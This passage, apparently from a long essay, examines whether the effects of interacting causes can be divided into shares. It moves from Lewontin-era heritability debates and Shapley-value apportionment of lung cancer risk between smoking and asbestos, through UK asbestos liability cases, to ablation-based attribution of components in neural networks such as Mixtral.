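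Huang and Mackay then reverse the procedure, letting dominance explain as much of the variance as it can and assigning only the rest to additivity. A variant that makes up half the copies and adds exactly 5 cm per copy has no dominance, but 67% of its variance now appears as dominance. In their simulations of traits that depend on many genes, each method of analysis almost always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance, whether or not its assumptions were true. In data on human height, an analysis that arbitrarily assumed the rarer variant was always recessive explained more of the variance than the additive analysis did, and so did one that paired variants at random as if each pair interacted.

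They built the alternative methods to expose a fallacy and don't propose that anyone use them. Breeders still need additive variance, but it isn't evidence about how genes work.

In Gusev's simulations of a trait that depends on the product of two variants, an additive model captures 80% of the variance when both variants have a frequency of 50%, but only 17% when both have a frequency of 5%. So if humans have strong epistasis that additive models largely miss, it is probably among rare variants, which current studies are too small to test for pairwise interactions.

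That possibility matters for twin studies. Identical twins share all their epistatic effects, but fraternal twins share only a quarter of those that involve pairs of variants, because they have to share both variants. Gusev uses the example of a 2025 study of school performance by Eftedal and colleagues, in which the correlations were 0.86 for identical twins and 0.49 for fraternal twins. The usual calculation gives a heritability of 74% and assigns 12% of the variance to the shared home. But if 20% of the variance were additive, 35% epistatic and 30% from the shared home, identical twins would have a correlation of 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.85, and fraternal twins 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.49. Both accounts fit the data about equally well, but the second assigns more than twice as much of the variance to the shared home.

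Twin studies do seem to get heritability wrong. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer writes in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that they put the heritability of most traits at 0.6 or higher, whereas the best current methods, which compare the DNA of members of the same family, give an average of about 0.3. Epistasis among rare variants might explain the gap. Gusev also allows that some other bias may be inflating the twin estimates, such as identical twins having more similar environments, in which case the gap is not evidence of interaction.

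### How many plants it takes

Lewontin had objected to inferring additivity from an ANOVA that shows little interaction. The psychologist Douglas Wahlsten added a statistical reason in *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990). He compared several simple models in which heredity and environment interact and found that ANOVA often fails to detect the interaction, because it has much less power to detect interactions than to detect each cause's average effect.

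The plant table shows how much harder it is to detect an interaction than an average effect of the same size. Fertilizer adds 20 cm on average, and it adds 20 cm more to genotype 2 than to genotype 1. If individual plants vary around these heights with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and an experimenter grows ten plants of each of the four kinds, a test at the 5% level will detect the average effect of fertilizer about 87% of the time and the interaction only about a third of the time. The interaction's standard error is twice as large because it is a difference between two differences, each based on groups of ten plants, while the average effect compares twenty plants with twenty others.

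The experimenter needs four times as many plants, or 160, to have the same chance of finding the interaction. Finding an interaction half as large would take sixteen times as many, or 640. If only one plant in ten goes without fertilizer, as in the field above, the number required nearly triples. Fisher concluded in 1923, from a trial on about a sixth of an acre, that potato varieties didn't differ in their response to manure.

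Wahlsten's objection is weaker against a study of 3.6 million people, but it applies fully to rare variants and to any study in which few people have experienced the unusual environments.

### Changing the scale

Fisher's reply about the flies also raises the possibility that an interaction may exist only because of the units chosen. For example, fertilizer might double the height of both genotypes in a new pair.

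| | No fertilizer | Fertilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Genotype B | 30 cm | 60 cm |

Fertilizer adds 10 cm to one genotype and 30 cm to the other, so the causes interact in centimetres. On a logarithmic scale, fertilizer always adds log 2 and genotype B always adds log 3, so their effects are exactly additive. Statisticians call such an interaction *removable* because a rescaling that keeps the heights in the same order eliminates it.

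No such rescaling removes the interaction in the original plant table, where both genotypes grow to 20 cm without fertilizer, but one grows to 30 cm and the other to 50 cm with it. Any rescaling has to give the two 20 cm plants the same value, so the genotypes don't differ without fertilizer. It also has to give the 50 cm plant a higher value than the 30 cm plant, so they do differ with it. The effect of genotype therefore depends on fertilizer whatever the scale.

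For two causes with two states each, changing the scale can remove an interaction if each cause moves the outcome in the same direction whatever the state of the other. It can't if one cause raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it, or has no effect, in another. Changing the scale therefore can't remove the interaction when norms of reaction cross, as they do in several of Lewontin's diagrams. It might remove the interaction in Jensen's diagram, where the lines for IQ spread apart but never cross.

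The size of the interaction variance doesn't show whether a change of scale can remove the interaction. If the four combinations in the new table are equally common, genes account for 64% of the variance in height, fertilizer for 29% and interaction for 7%. The original field has exactly the same shares when 90% of its plants get fertilizer. Taking logarithms removes all of the interaction in the new table, but no change of scale can remove it in the original field.

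Even where logarithms work, as they did for the cannon, it is unclear whether a share of log height answers a question about height. The 60 cm plant and the 10 cm plant differ by 50 cm. Genotype B alone adds 20 cm and fertilizer alone adds 10 cm, which leaves a surplus of 20 cm. On the logarithmic scale there is no surplus, and genotype accounts for 61% of the difference and fertilizer for 39%. But saying that genotype supplied 61% of the 50 cm, or about 31 cm, divides the surplus in a way the logarithm doesn't justify. The shares should also be of the difference in logarithms, not of the logarithm itself, which depends on the unit of measurement. The 10 cm starting height makes up 56% of the logarithm of 60 cm, but 72% if the heights are in millimetres.

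Wahlsten warns that transforming the data can conceal useful relationships. Suppose a grower who sells plants by the centimetre has enough fertilizer for one plant. It would add 30 cm to a plant of genotype B but only 10 cm to one of genotype A. On a logarithmic scale, fertilizer has the same effect on both genotypes because it doubles the height of each, but that result doesn't show the grower which plant to fertilize. A biologist who wants to know whether fertilizer acts on the same process in both genotypes might reasonably prefer the logarithmic scale, since the doubling in both suggests that it does.

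The choice of scale hardly matters when the outcome varies little compared with its average. The standard deviation of adult height is only about 4% of the mean, and a logarithm is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so the 23andMe result would probably have been much the same in logarithms. The scale matters more for the flies, whose facet counts differ by a factor of seven, and most for an outcome such as an IQ score, which has no natural unit. Whether genes and schooling interact in their effect on IQ may depend partly on how the test's designers spaced the scores.

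### Two kinds of question

Tabery thinks the dispute has lasted because the two sides were asking different questions. Fisher, who belonged to a biometric tradition, asked how much of the variation in a population goes with each source, while Hogben, who belonged to a developmental tradition, asked how genes and environment combine to produce an organism. Fisher treated an interaction as a statistical quantity that complicated the sum of the separate contributions, and that he could test for and, if need be, dismiss or rescale. Hogben treated it as a class of variation in its own right, produced when a particular constitution develops in a particular environment. According to a review of Tabery's later book, *Beyond Versus*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that Jensen and Lewontin were also "largely talking past one another".

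Oftedal gives a related diagnosis, using a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. When someone presses a key and the cursor moves, pressing the key is the triggering cause, and the wiring and software that connect the two are structuring causes. Heritability analysis treats genetic differences as triggering causes and takes the environments and pathways of development as given. Sesardic accepts this because scientists often hold the background fixed to find a cause, while Lewontin focuses on what happens when the background changes.

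In *Crossing the 'explanatory divide'* (2015), a reply to Tabery, Sesardic accepts that there are two approaches, dividing up variation and studying mechanisms. He argues that if the first is legitimate alongside the second, Lewontin was wrong to call the variance shares useless. He adds that behavioural geneticists never thought mechanisms unimportant, and neglected them only because they knew too little about genes and brains to study them.

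Both diagnoses explain a good deal, but neither fully answers Hogben's letter. Hogben did say that the underlying worry was about development, but his calculation used Fisher's own measure to find "how much" the variance would change if the environment were uniform. It gave two answers, one of them an increase. Sesardic is therefore only partly right, because Hogben's objection also applies to people who only want to know how much of the variation is due to genes.

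The reply to Lewontin works for prediction where the evidence for additivity is strongest. Common variants have almost the same effect on height and many other traits whatever other common variants a person has, and a model that adds up their effects will predict well among people like those in the study. Gusev points out that additive models can predict accurately even when the underlying biology is epistatic, so accurate prediction doesn't show that the effects of changing genes would also add up.

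Gusev illustrated this difference by simulating edits to people's genomes that were meant to lower a trait such as cholesterol. Each edit disabled whichever of the person's variants had the largest average effect. When the epistasis was mostly among rare variants, the edits often raised the trait, and a few people ran out of variants to edit while their levels were still high. When the epistasis was spread over variants of all frequencies, so that most of it appeared as additive variance, the edits generally worked.

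The effect of a change in the environment is harder to predict, because the studies can't cover conditions that their participants never experienced. Probably few of the 23andMe customers grew up in a famine. The finding that the effects of their height variants add up is good evidence about the height of people in similar conditions, but it tells us very little about what the same variants would do in children who don't get enough to eat.

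## Rules that divide a joint effect

Strengths measured against a stated alternative may not add up to the whole outcome, so a court dividing a fixed sum of damages needs another rule. The usual example is lung cancer in people who smoked and also worked with asbestos. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) take the risks for this example from Hilt and colleagues' 1986 study of the Norwegian county of Telemark.

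| Risk of lung cancer | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.51% |

Smoking alone has an effect of 0.83 percentage points, and asbestos alone has an effect of 0.55. Their joint effect is 4.39 points, so the surplus over the sum of their separate effects is 3.01 points, more than two thirds of the joint effect.

A logarithmic scale would remove most of this interaction. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 7.9 and asbestos alone by 5.6. Together they multiply it by 38, compared with the 44 expected if their separate effects multiplied. But hospitals and insurers pay by the case. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes how epidemiologists argued in 1980 that public health decisions should compare differences in risk, because these correspond to numbers of cases. On that scale, most of the increase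 to be divided is the surplus over the sum of the two separate effects.

### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

If workers with both exposures had never smoked, their risk would have been 0.67% instead of 4.51%, which is 85% lower. Without asbestos it would have been 0.95%, which is 79% lower. These two percentages, which epidemiologists call attributable fractions, add up to 164%. Each one is a removal effect divided by the total risk.

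The cases attributed to each exposure can add up to more than the total because some cases count twice. Pearce and Greenland imagine 1,000 people with both exposures, 35 of whom get lung cancer. One of them would have got it anyway, 9 got it because of smoking alone, 4 because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because they had both exposures. Without smoking there would have been 30 fewer cases, and without asbestos 25 fewer, and both figures include the same 21 people. Counting them twice is useful to a health ministry, since a ban on either exposure would have prevented their cancers.

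Phenylketonuria occurs only when a person has a genetic mutation and consumes phenylalanine, so the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon argued in 1968 that it was 100% genetic and 100% environmental.

Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health...*, complains that researchers still force the causes of disease to add up to 100%, though this has been known to be an error since the 1930s. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States. Their best estimates included 35% for diet and 30% for tobacco, and the full list added up to 97%. They had warned that a neat balance sheet was inappropriate because causes act together, but they decided to ignore the problem and hoped nobody would add up the figures, which people then did. When Peto revised the table in 1985, he added a line giving the total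 as "200 or more".

The fractions for different causes can add up to less than 100%, although Krieger says they must add up to more. The two dressings that supply the same nutrient add 12 cm together, and removing either one reduces that by only 2 cm, so each has a fraction of 17%. The sum is high when most of the outcome needs both causes and low when either one would usually have been enough.

Krieger also criticizes people who calculate causes' shares from variation. In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein found that tissues whose stem cells divide more often tend to have more cancer, with a correlation of 0.81. They squared this to get 65% and concluded that chance errors in cell division explained about two thirds of the differences in risk, leaving a third for environment and inheritance. Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin replied by imagining a new chemical that doubles the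 rate of every cancer. It would cause half of all cases but leave the correlation unchanged, because Tomasetti and Vogelstein had plotted the rates on a logarithmic scale, where doubling shifts them all up by the same amount.

### Averaging over the possible orders

To divide the total, we have to count the surplus only once. One way is to add the causes one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. Starting from the 0.12% risk of a non-smoker without asbestos exposure, smoking adds 0.83 percentage points and asbestos adds another 3.56. If asbestos comes first, it adds 0.55 points and smoking adds another 3.84. Both orders account for all 4.39 points, but whichever cause comes last is credited with the entire surplus.

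A cause's *Shapley value* is the average of what it adds to the outcome over all the orders in which the causes can be introduced. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for players in a game to share what they gain by cooperating, and researchers now also use it to divide credit among the units of a neural network.

| Percentage points of risk | Smoking | Asbestos | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
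| Smoking added first | 0.83 | 3.56 | 4.39 |
| Asbestos added first | 3.84 | 0.55 | 4.39 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.335 | 2.055 | 4.39 |

If two causes have solo effects *a* and *b* and a surplus *s*, their joint effect is *a* + *b* + *s*. The cause with solo effect *a* adds *a* when it comes first and *a* + *s*, its removal effect, when it comes last, so its average is *a* + *s*/2. The other cause's average is *b* + *s*/2. Each cause therefore gets its solo effect plus half of the surplus, and the two shares add up to the joint effect.

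In the plant table, genotype 2 alone adds nothing, fertilizer alone adds 10 cm, and the two together add 30 cm, a surplus of 20 cm. Splitting the surplus equally credits 10 cm to genotype 2 and 20 cm to fertilizer. The baseline plant's height of 20 cm is not divided.

In the half-fertilized field, the genotype averages also differ by 10 cm and the fertilizer averages by 20 cm. These gaps match the Shapley values because, with two causes, each cause's Shapley value is the average of its effect when the other is absent and its effect when the other is present. When 90% of plants get fertilizer, the gap between the genotype averages grows to 18 cm, but the genotype's Shapley value stays at 10 cm. The Shapley value depends only on the four heights, not on the makeup of the population, so it avoids a problem Lewontin found in the analysis of variance.

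Shapley also proved that his rule is the only one that meets these four conditions. The shares must add up to the joint effect, and a cause that never changes the outcome must get nothing. Interchangeable causes must get equal shares. If the outcome is a sum of separate parts, each cause's share of the whole must be the sum of its shares of the parts.

The extra 30 cm consists of 10 cm that fertilizer adds alone and 20 cm that appears only when both causes are present. Genotype adds nothing to the 10 cm, so under the conditions fertilizer gets all of it. Neither cause produces any of the 20 cm without the other, so they are interchangeable there and get 10 cm each. This equal split comes from the condition about interchangeable causes. Someone who wanted to give genes three quarters of every surplus would reject that condition, and no measurement of the plants would prove them wrong.

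The average also ignores the order in which things happened. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes an experiment about two people, Jones and Cooper, who will each win $1,000 if their coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails, and they win nothing. In the experiment, 92% of participants said Jones would blame Cooper more than Cooper would blame Jones. The two tosses were equally necessary for the loss, so a rule that ignores order would treat them alike. If we used the actual order for a man who started smoking at 14 and working with asbestos at 30, asbestos would get 79% of the risk and smoking 18%.

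### Workers of different types

The calculation so far divides a risk, but a worker who sues already has cancer. Luo and colleagues start from what would have happened to that worker under each of the four combinations of exposures. They assume that neither exposure ever prevents lung cancer, which leaves six types of people. One type never gets the disease. For the other five, the researchers divide responsibility equally among the exposures that played an active part.

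| How the cancer depends on the exposures | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both exposures | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Either exposure is enough | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Depends only on smoking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Depends only on asbestos | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Happens anyway | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Nobody can tell which type a particular worker is. Luo and colleagues therefore average the shares over the types, weighting each type by how common it is among people with both exposures who got cancer. To work out the weights from the four risks, they assume no confounding, meaning that people with different exposures don't differ in other ways that affect their risk. The non-smokers' risk is then the risk the smokers would have had if they hadn't smoked.

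Suppose 10,000 workers both smoke and are exposed to asbestos, and 451 of them get lung cancer. Of these, 12 would have got it without either exposure. Smoking alone would have added 83 cases, and asbestos alone 55. Some people may belong to both groups, because either exposure was enough for them. If there are *p* such people, the other groups are as follows.

- The cancer depended only on smoking for 83 − *p* people.
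- It depended only on asbestos for 55 − *p* people.
- It needed both exposures for the rest, who number 301 + *p*.

The four risks don't determine *p*, which could be anything from 0 to 55. Between 67% and 79% of the cancers therefore needed both exposures. But smoking's total responsibility is

(83 − *p*) + *p*/2 + (301 + *p*)/2 = 233.5

and *p* cancels out. Smoking is responsible for 233.5 of the 451 cancers, or 51.77%. The same calculation gives asbestos 205.5, or 45.57%, and the 12 cases that would have happened anyway are the remaining 2.66%.

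Dividing the Shapley values, 2.335 and 2.055, by the total risk of 4.51 gives the same two percentages. They match because the equal split is the Shapley value for each worker. If the cancer needs both exposures, smoking has a solo effect of 0 and a removal effect of one cancer, which average to a half. If either exposure is enough, the two effects are reversed and the average is still a half. Averaging over all workers then gives the Shapley value of their average risk.

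Both assumptions are open to doubt. If asbestos workers also breathed in other harmful dusts, the calculation would attribute the damage from those dusts to asbestos. In the table, each exposure raises the average risk, which is consistent with the assumption that neither exposure protects anyone. But that assumption could still be false, since an exposure could protect a few people and harm many more.

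### Whether this answers Lewontin

Lewontin said that when causes interact, no definite amount of a single event belongs to each cause. Luo and colleagues do produce definite amounts, which add up to 100% because their rule requires it for every type of worker. The sum is therefore no evidence that a cancer has parts belonging to different causes. The same rule gives the mortar mixer and the bricklayer half a wall each. Neither man built half of the wall, though they could reasonably agree to share their pay that way.

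The Shapley value also gives asbestos a 50% share whether the cancer needed both exposures or either was enough. Without asbestos, the worker would have stayed healthy in the first case but still developed cancer in the second. Carolina Sartorio uses a similar pair of cases, in which two assassins fire at the same moment and either both bullets are needed to kill the victim or each is enough. Each bullet is closer to being necessary in the first case and to being sufficient in the second, so a measure of causal contribution will rank the cases differently depending on which of these it tracks. The Shapley value averages necessity and sufficiency, so it gives the same answer in both cases.

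Causal contribution also matters outside the courts, in debates about war. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, notes that some writers argue civilians are immune from attack because their causal contributions to an unjust war are typically very small. That argument requires a way to measure each person's contribution, and different measures could protect different people.

An average of 50% can also hide how individuals became ill. Pearce and Greenland describe a group of two people, neither of whom falls ill without exposure. One falls ill with either exposure and the other only with both, so there is one case with either exposure alone and two with both. The surplus is zero, even though the second person's illness requires both exposures. The risks would be the same if one person responded only to the first exposure and the other only to the second. The rule assigns 50% to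 each exposure in both groups, although each person's illness has two active causes in the first group and only one in the second.

Under the rule, smoking's share of each worker's cancer is 0%, 50% or 100%. The 51.77% is the average share we should expect if we know only that a worker had both exposures and got cancer.

We can check the Shapley values for the two competitive bricklayers against the number of bricks each man laid. They would have laid 300 and 200 bricks alone, and together they laid 580, so the Shapley values are 340 and 240. But the men laid 350 and 230. So even where an outcome has intrinsic shares, the Shapley values don't necessarily match them. Someone might still defend the Shapley values as a fair way to credit each man for spurring on the other.

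### Other rules for the same workers

Luo and colleagues try three more rules on the Telemark figures.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split among active exposures | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| Larger share for background | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Heavier on smoking | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2% |
| Heavier on the workplace | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2% |

The rule that gives the workplace a larger share assigns 60% to asbestos when the cancer needed both exposures. It still assigns 20% to asbestos when the cancer depended only on smoking, because the employer created a hazardous environment, so that 20% does not measure what caused the cancer.

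Two of the rules give ranges because *p* doesn't cancel out as it does under the equal split. For each additional person for whom either exposure alone was enough, there must be one more who needed both, one fewer who needed only smoking, and one fewer who needed only the other exposure. Under the equal split, smoking gains half a case from each of the two added people and loses one whole case, so its total stays the same. Under an unequal split, the gains and losses can differ, though here the uncertainty is only about one percentage point.

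We could also divide the surplus in proportion to the solo effects. Smoking would then get 59% and asbestos 39%. In the plant table, fertilizer would get all the extra 30 cm, because genotype 2 has no effect alone. We can't apply the rule to the mixer and the bricklayer, because both solo effects are zero.

Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to people who know the legal or medical context. The choice matters less when one cause dominates. If the risk from asbestos alone were 4% instead of 0.67%, the equal split would assign 82% to asbestos and 15% to smoking, and even the rule that assigns more to smoking would assign it about a third.

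### Why courts divide anyway

The best defence of these rules is practical. A court has to decide who pays, and if it refuses to divide the damages, one party pays everything or the victim goes without. A stated rule at least lets people predict the result and argue about the rule itself. The same is true for a compensation fund that has to collect a fixed budget from tobacco and asbestos companies. A health ministry deciding which exposure to reduce should instead use the 85% and 79%, along with the costs, because it wants to know how many cancers each reduction would prevent.

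If damage is not divided, a party that contributed only part of the risk can be liable for the whole, as happened in the case of Enid Costello. She worked at a factory in Cheshire from 1966 to 1984 and died in 2006 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in all or nearly all cases. The trial judge found that asbestos in the general air gave her a risk of 24 cases per million, and that asbestos at the factory raised it by 18%, to 28.39. Her employer argued that it should be liable only if it had at least doubled her risk. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), and the company was liable for all of the damage.

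If the company had paid in proportion to the risk it created, it would have owed 4.39/28.39, or about 15%. British courts had briefly used that rule. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords, then the highest court, made each employer liable only for its contribution to the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the risk could be divided even though the disease could not. Victims then recovered only part of their damages if some of their former employers had gone out of business. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma the same year, making every responsible employer liable for the whole. Lord Phillips, who gave the main judgment in Costello's case, called the consequences for an employer with a small share of the exposure "draconian", but Parliament evidently thought it worse for victims to be undercompensated.

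Courts find some diseases, such as asbestosis, much easier to divide than others. The severity of asbestosis depends on how much dust a person has inhaled, so judges make each employer pay for its share of the damage. This fits Sober's condition, since each employer added to the same quantity, the inhaled dust, and the harm depends on the total. The severity of lung cancer, by contrast, doesn't depend on the dose once the cancer has started.

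When all the dust is asbestos, judges can still divide liability for a lung cancer according to how much each employer added to the risk. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man who died of lung cancer had inhaled asbestos while working for a series of employers. According to Cooley, a law firm, the six employers who were sued were responsible for 35.2% of his exposure. The trial judge awarded £61,600, which is 35.2% of £175,000, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The 2006 Act didn't prevent this because it applies only to mesothelioma.

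Dividing responsibility between smoking and asbestos is harder, and judges don't rely on risk alone. Blackmore, a painter and decorator, had smoked for decades and had also worked with asbestos. Brachers, another law firm, reports that the employer's medical expert put the relative risk from smoking at four to five times that from asbestos, and that the employer wanted the damages cut by at least 85%. The judge cut them by 30%. Keoghs' *Blackmore v Department for Communities and Local Government* (2017) records that the Court of Appeal upheld this, although the judge had found that smoking contributed much more to the risk. The court also considered blame, and an employer who negligently exposes workers to asbestos is more to blame than a smoker who damages his own lungs. A causal rule would still help in such a case by showing how much of the final split came from the risks and how much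 from the judge's view of who behaved worse.

### Contributing to a causing

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, denies that an outcome like this has parts to share out. Kaiserman compares causing an effect to surrounding a tree. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, neither surrounds it alone, and it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounds it more than Bob does. But if Alice has longer arms, she contributes more to surrounding it. Similarly, when a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a crash, neither causes a part of the crash, but one may contribute more to causing it.

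Kaiserman's main example is a company committee that votes unanimously not to replace old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the other three members have one each. No member's vote made a difference, because the motion would have passed without it, and the injury can't be split into parts that different members caused. Yet the chair seems to have contributed more than any other member.

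To measure this, Kaiserman looks for sets of votes that were just enough to pass the motion. The motion needed three of the five votes, so the chair plus any other member is enough, and so are the other three members together. Because there are four such sets, Kaiserman says the votes caused the injury four times over. Within each set, a member's degree of contribution is the probability of the injury given that member's vote, divided by the sum of these probabilities for everyone in the set.

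Suppose each member was equally likely to vote either way. When the chair votes for the motion, it passes if at least one other member agrees, which has a probability of 87.5%. When an ordinary member votes for it, the probability that it passes is 62.5%. In a set of the chair and one other member, the chair therefore contributed 0.875/(0.875 + 0.625), or 58%, and the other member 42%. In the set of three ordinary members, each contributed a third.

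The probabilities have to describe what would happen if someone made the member vote that way. Otherwise, a member who happened to favour motions in summer, when most others did too, would seem to have more influence than one who favoured them in winter.

Unlike the equal split, this measure distinguishes the two kinds of worker. If either exposure was enough, there were two causings of the cancer, and each exposure contributed 100% to its own. If the cancer needed both, there was one causing, and the exposures shared it. But the shares depend on how common the exposures are, so they can change even if nothing in the worker's lungs does. For a worker whose cancer needed both, the probability of cancer given one exposure is the probability of the other exposure. If 10% of people in the area work with asbestos and 50% smoke, smoking contributed 0.1/0.6, or 17%, and asbestos 83%. If 50% worked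 with asbestos, the split would be 50:50.

Kaiserman accepts that degrees of contribution depend on which facts we hold fixed. They also depend on how many causes we count, so the drunk driver's contribution shrinks if we also count the tyres and the slope of the road. This may be reasonable when people compare causes in conversation, because they usually share some idea of what is normal. It is more awkward in court, where the two sides would argue about which background facts to hold fixed.

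Kaiserman nevertheless wants courts to use the measure. In the American case of Palsgraf, a railway guard helped a man onto a moving train, the man dropped a package of fireworks, and the explosion tipped over scales that injured a woman on the platform. The court did not hold the railway liable. Kaiserman's explanation is that the guard's contribution was negligible, because the injury was so unlikely given what the guard did. But the measure divides that probability by a sum that includes the probabilities for the other causes. If the guard's action and one other event each gave the injury a one-in-a-million chance, each contributed 50%. A low probability may be a good reason not to hold the railway liable, but it doesn't by itself make the guard's contribution small.

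Under Kaiserman's proposal, defendants would pay only in proportion to their contribution. If two companies' faulty equipment starts two small fires that merge and burn down a house, the traditional rule lets the owner sue either company for the full loss. Kaiserman would make each pay its share, as Australian courts have done for some kinds of claim since the early 2000s. If either fire alone would have destroyed the house, each fire counts as a separate causing of the loss, and each company contributed 100% to its own, so the contributions add up to 200%. The court would then need another rule to stop the owner from collecting twice.

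## What carries over to the components of a network

Researchers can rerun an artificial neural network with a component missing, whereas nobody can rerun the night the house burnt with one fire missing, or raise Jane again with other genes. A network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives into one number and passes it on. Training fixes the strengths of the connections, and after that the same input always produces the same numbers inside the network. *Ablation* means switching off a component, or replacing its output, to see how the network's behaviour changes. Researchers can ablate any set of components while keeping the input the same, so they can measure solo effects, removal effects and surpluses directly. Many then give each component a score.

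### Scoring neurons by ablation

The practice comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose after damage to it. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000), in *Who Does What?*, called the contribution of a neural element "elusive and ill defined" and proposed a definition they could test. They gave each neuron a number, summed the numbers for the neurons left intact, and applied a function to the total. They chose the numbers and the function so that the result came as close as possible to the network's measured performance.

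The researchers tested this on a ten-neuron network that they had built by hand to mislead simpler methods. Three of the neurons could compensate for each other, so ablating one neuron at a time missed their importance. The researchers fitted their numbers to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of intact and ablated neurons, and the importance of the three neurons was clear from the fitted numbers. On a test set of 230 combinations, predicted and actual performance had a correlation of 0.9978.

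*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) used Shapley values instead. It treated each element as a player in a game whose payoff is the network's performance, and called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The early versions needed an estimate of performance under every possible combination of ablations. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2006) introduced variants that could handle networks of up to 100 elements and tried them on simulated agents searching for food.

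Ablating components one at a time can greatly understate how much one of them contributes. In a later study, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a network of 19 neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Ablating neuron 0 alone hardly changed the score, yet neuron 0 had the largest Shapley value.

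Neuron 0 stands for the action of doing nothing, and a loop from the neuron to itself normally suppresses it. Without the loop, an input from neuron −4 drives neuron 0 so strongly that the player freezes. Removing the loop did more damage than removing any other connection, but removing the loop and the input together restored the score. Ablating the whole neuron removes both connections, so it does no harm.

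We can simplify this by counting normal play as 1 and frozen play as 0.

| | Input from neuron −4 intact | Input removed |
|---|---|---|
| Loop intact | 1 | 1 |
| Loop removed | 0 | 1 |

If the network starts with neither connection, adding the loop first changes nothing and adding it second raises the score by 1, so the loop's Shapley value is ½. Adding the input first lowers the score by 1 and adding it second changes nothing, so the input's Shapley value is −½. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs in the full network, where the loop had a large positive value and the input a large negative one.

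Researchers have since applied the method to practical networks. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) divided the accuracy of the image classifier Inception-v3 among its 17,216 filters, units that each respond to some pattern in an image. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its average over a set of images. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference.

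Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended the analysis to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight sub-networks called experts, and the model picks two of the eight for each piece of text. They scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, on identifying languages and on naming capital cities. They then checked the arithmetic scores by removing experts and testing the model on a separate set of school maths problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero.

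They also scored the 1,987 filters of a network that generates pictures of faces, this time by how much each filter contributed to every pixel. Removing a group of filters associated with brown hair turned the hair blond, and removing a group associated with teeth produced smiles with closed lips.

### Lewontin's premises

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study norms of reaction, but admitted that nobody could obtain them for complex human traits. A network has a norm of reaction for every input, a table that gives its output for each combination of intact and ablated components. With *n* components the table has 2ⁿ entries, which is 1,024 for ten neurons, about 10⁷⁷ for Mixtral's experts, and a number more than 5,000 digits long for the filters of Inception-v3. Dixit and colleagues took nearly nine days on one graphics processor to sample 1,000 of the possible orders in which Mixtral's experts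 could be introduced.

So researchers know only a tiny part of the table for any large network. But they can fill in any entry they want by running the network once more, whereas nobody can find out how tall Jane would have been with different genes. Luo and colleagues could not tell whether a particular worker's cancer needed both exposures. With two components and one input, four runs are enough to show whether the outcome needed both components.

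Lewontin's premise that the causes interact clearly holds for the loop and the input in the game-playing network. How strongly the components of modern language models interact has to be measured. His other premise, that interacting causes have no definite shares of a single event, would hold even if we knew the result of every combination of causes. If we ran the building site with neither the mixer nor the bricklayer, with each alone, and with both, only the last run would produce a wall. We would know all four results and still need a rule for dividing the wall between the mixer and the bricklayer.

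His complaint about populations partly applies here. For a single input and a fixed way of ablating, a component's Shapley value depends only on the table, not on a population of inputs. But most published scores are averages over many inputs. In Mixtral, factual questions relied mostly on the first and last layers and arithmetic on the middle ones, so the ranking of the experts would change with the mixture of questions. In the same way, heritability in the plant example changed with the proportion of plants that got fertilizer.

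Shapley values can be combined across tasks, which gives them an advantage over heritability. If performance on a mixture of tasks is the average of performance on each task, a component's Shapley value for the mixture is the same average of its values for the tasks. Anyone who has the separate values can therefore calculate its value for a new mixture of those tasks without running the network again. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that hospitals unable to share patients' data could each calculate values for a common model and then combine them. Variance shares for two populations can't be combined in this way, because the variance of the combined population also depends on the difference between the two populations' averages.

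### The ablation value is a contrast

Northcott measured a cause's strength against a stated contrast, and ablation also requires a contrast. When researchers ablate a component, they have to replace its output with another value, because later parts of the network use that output in their calculations.

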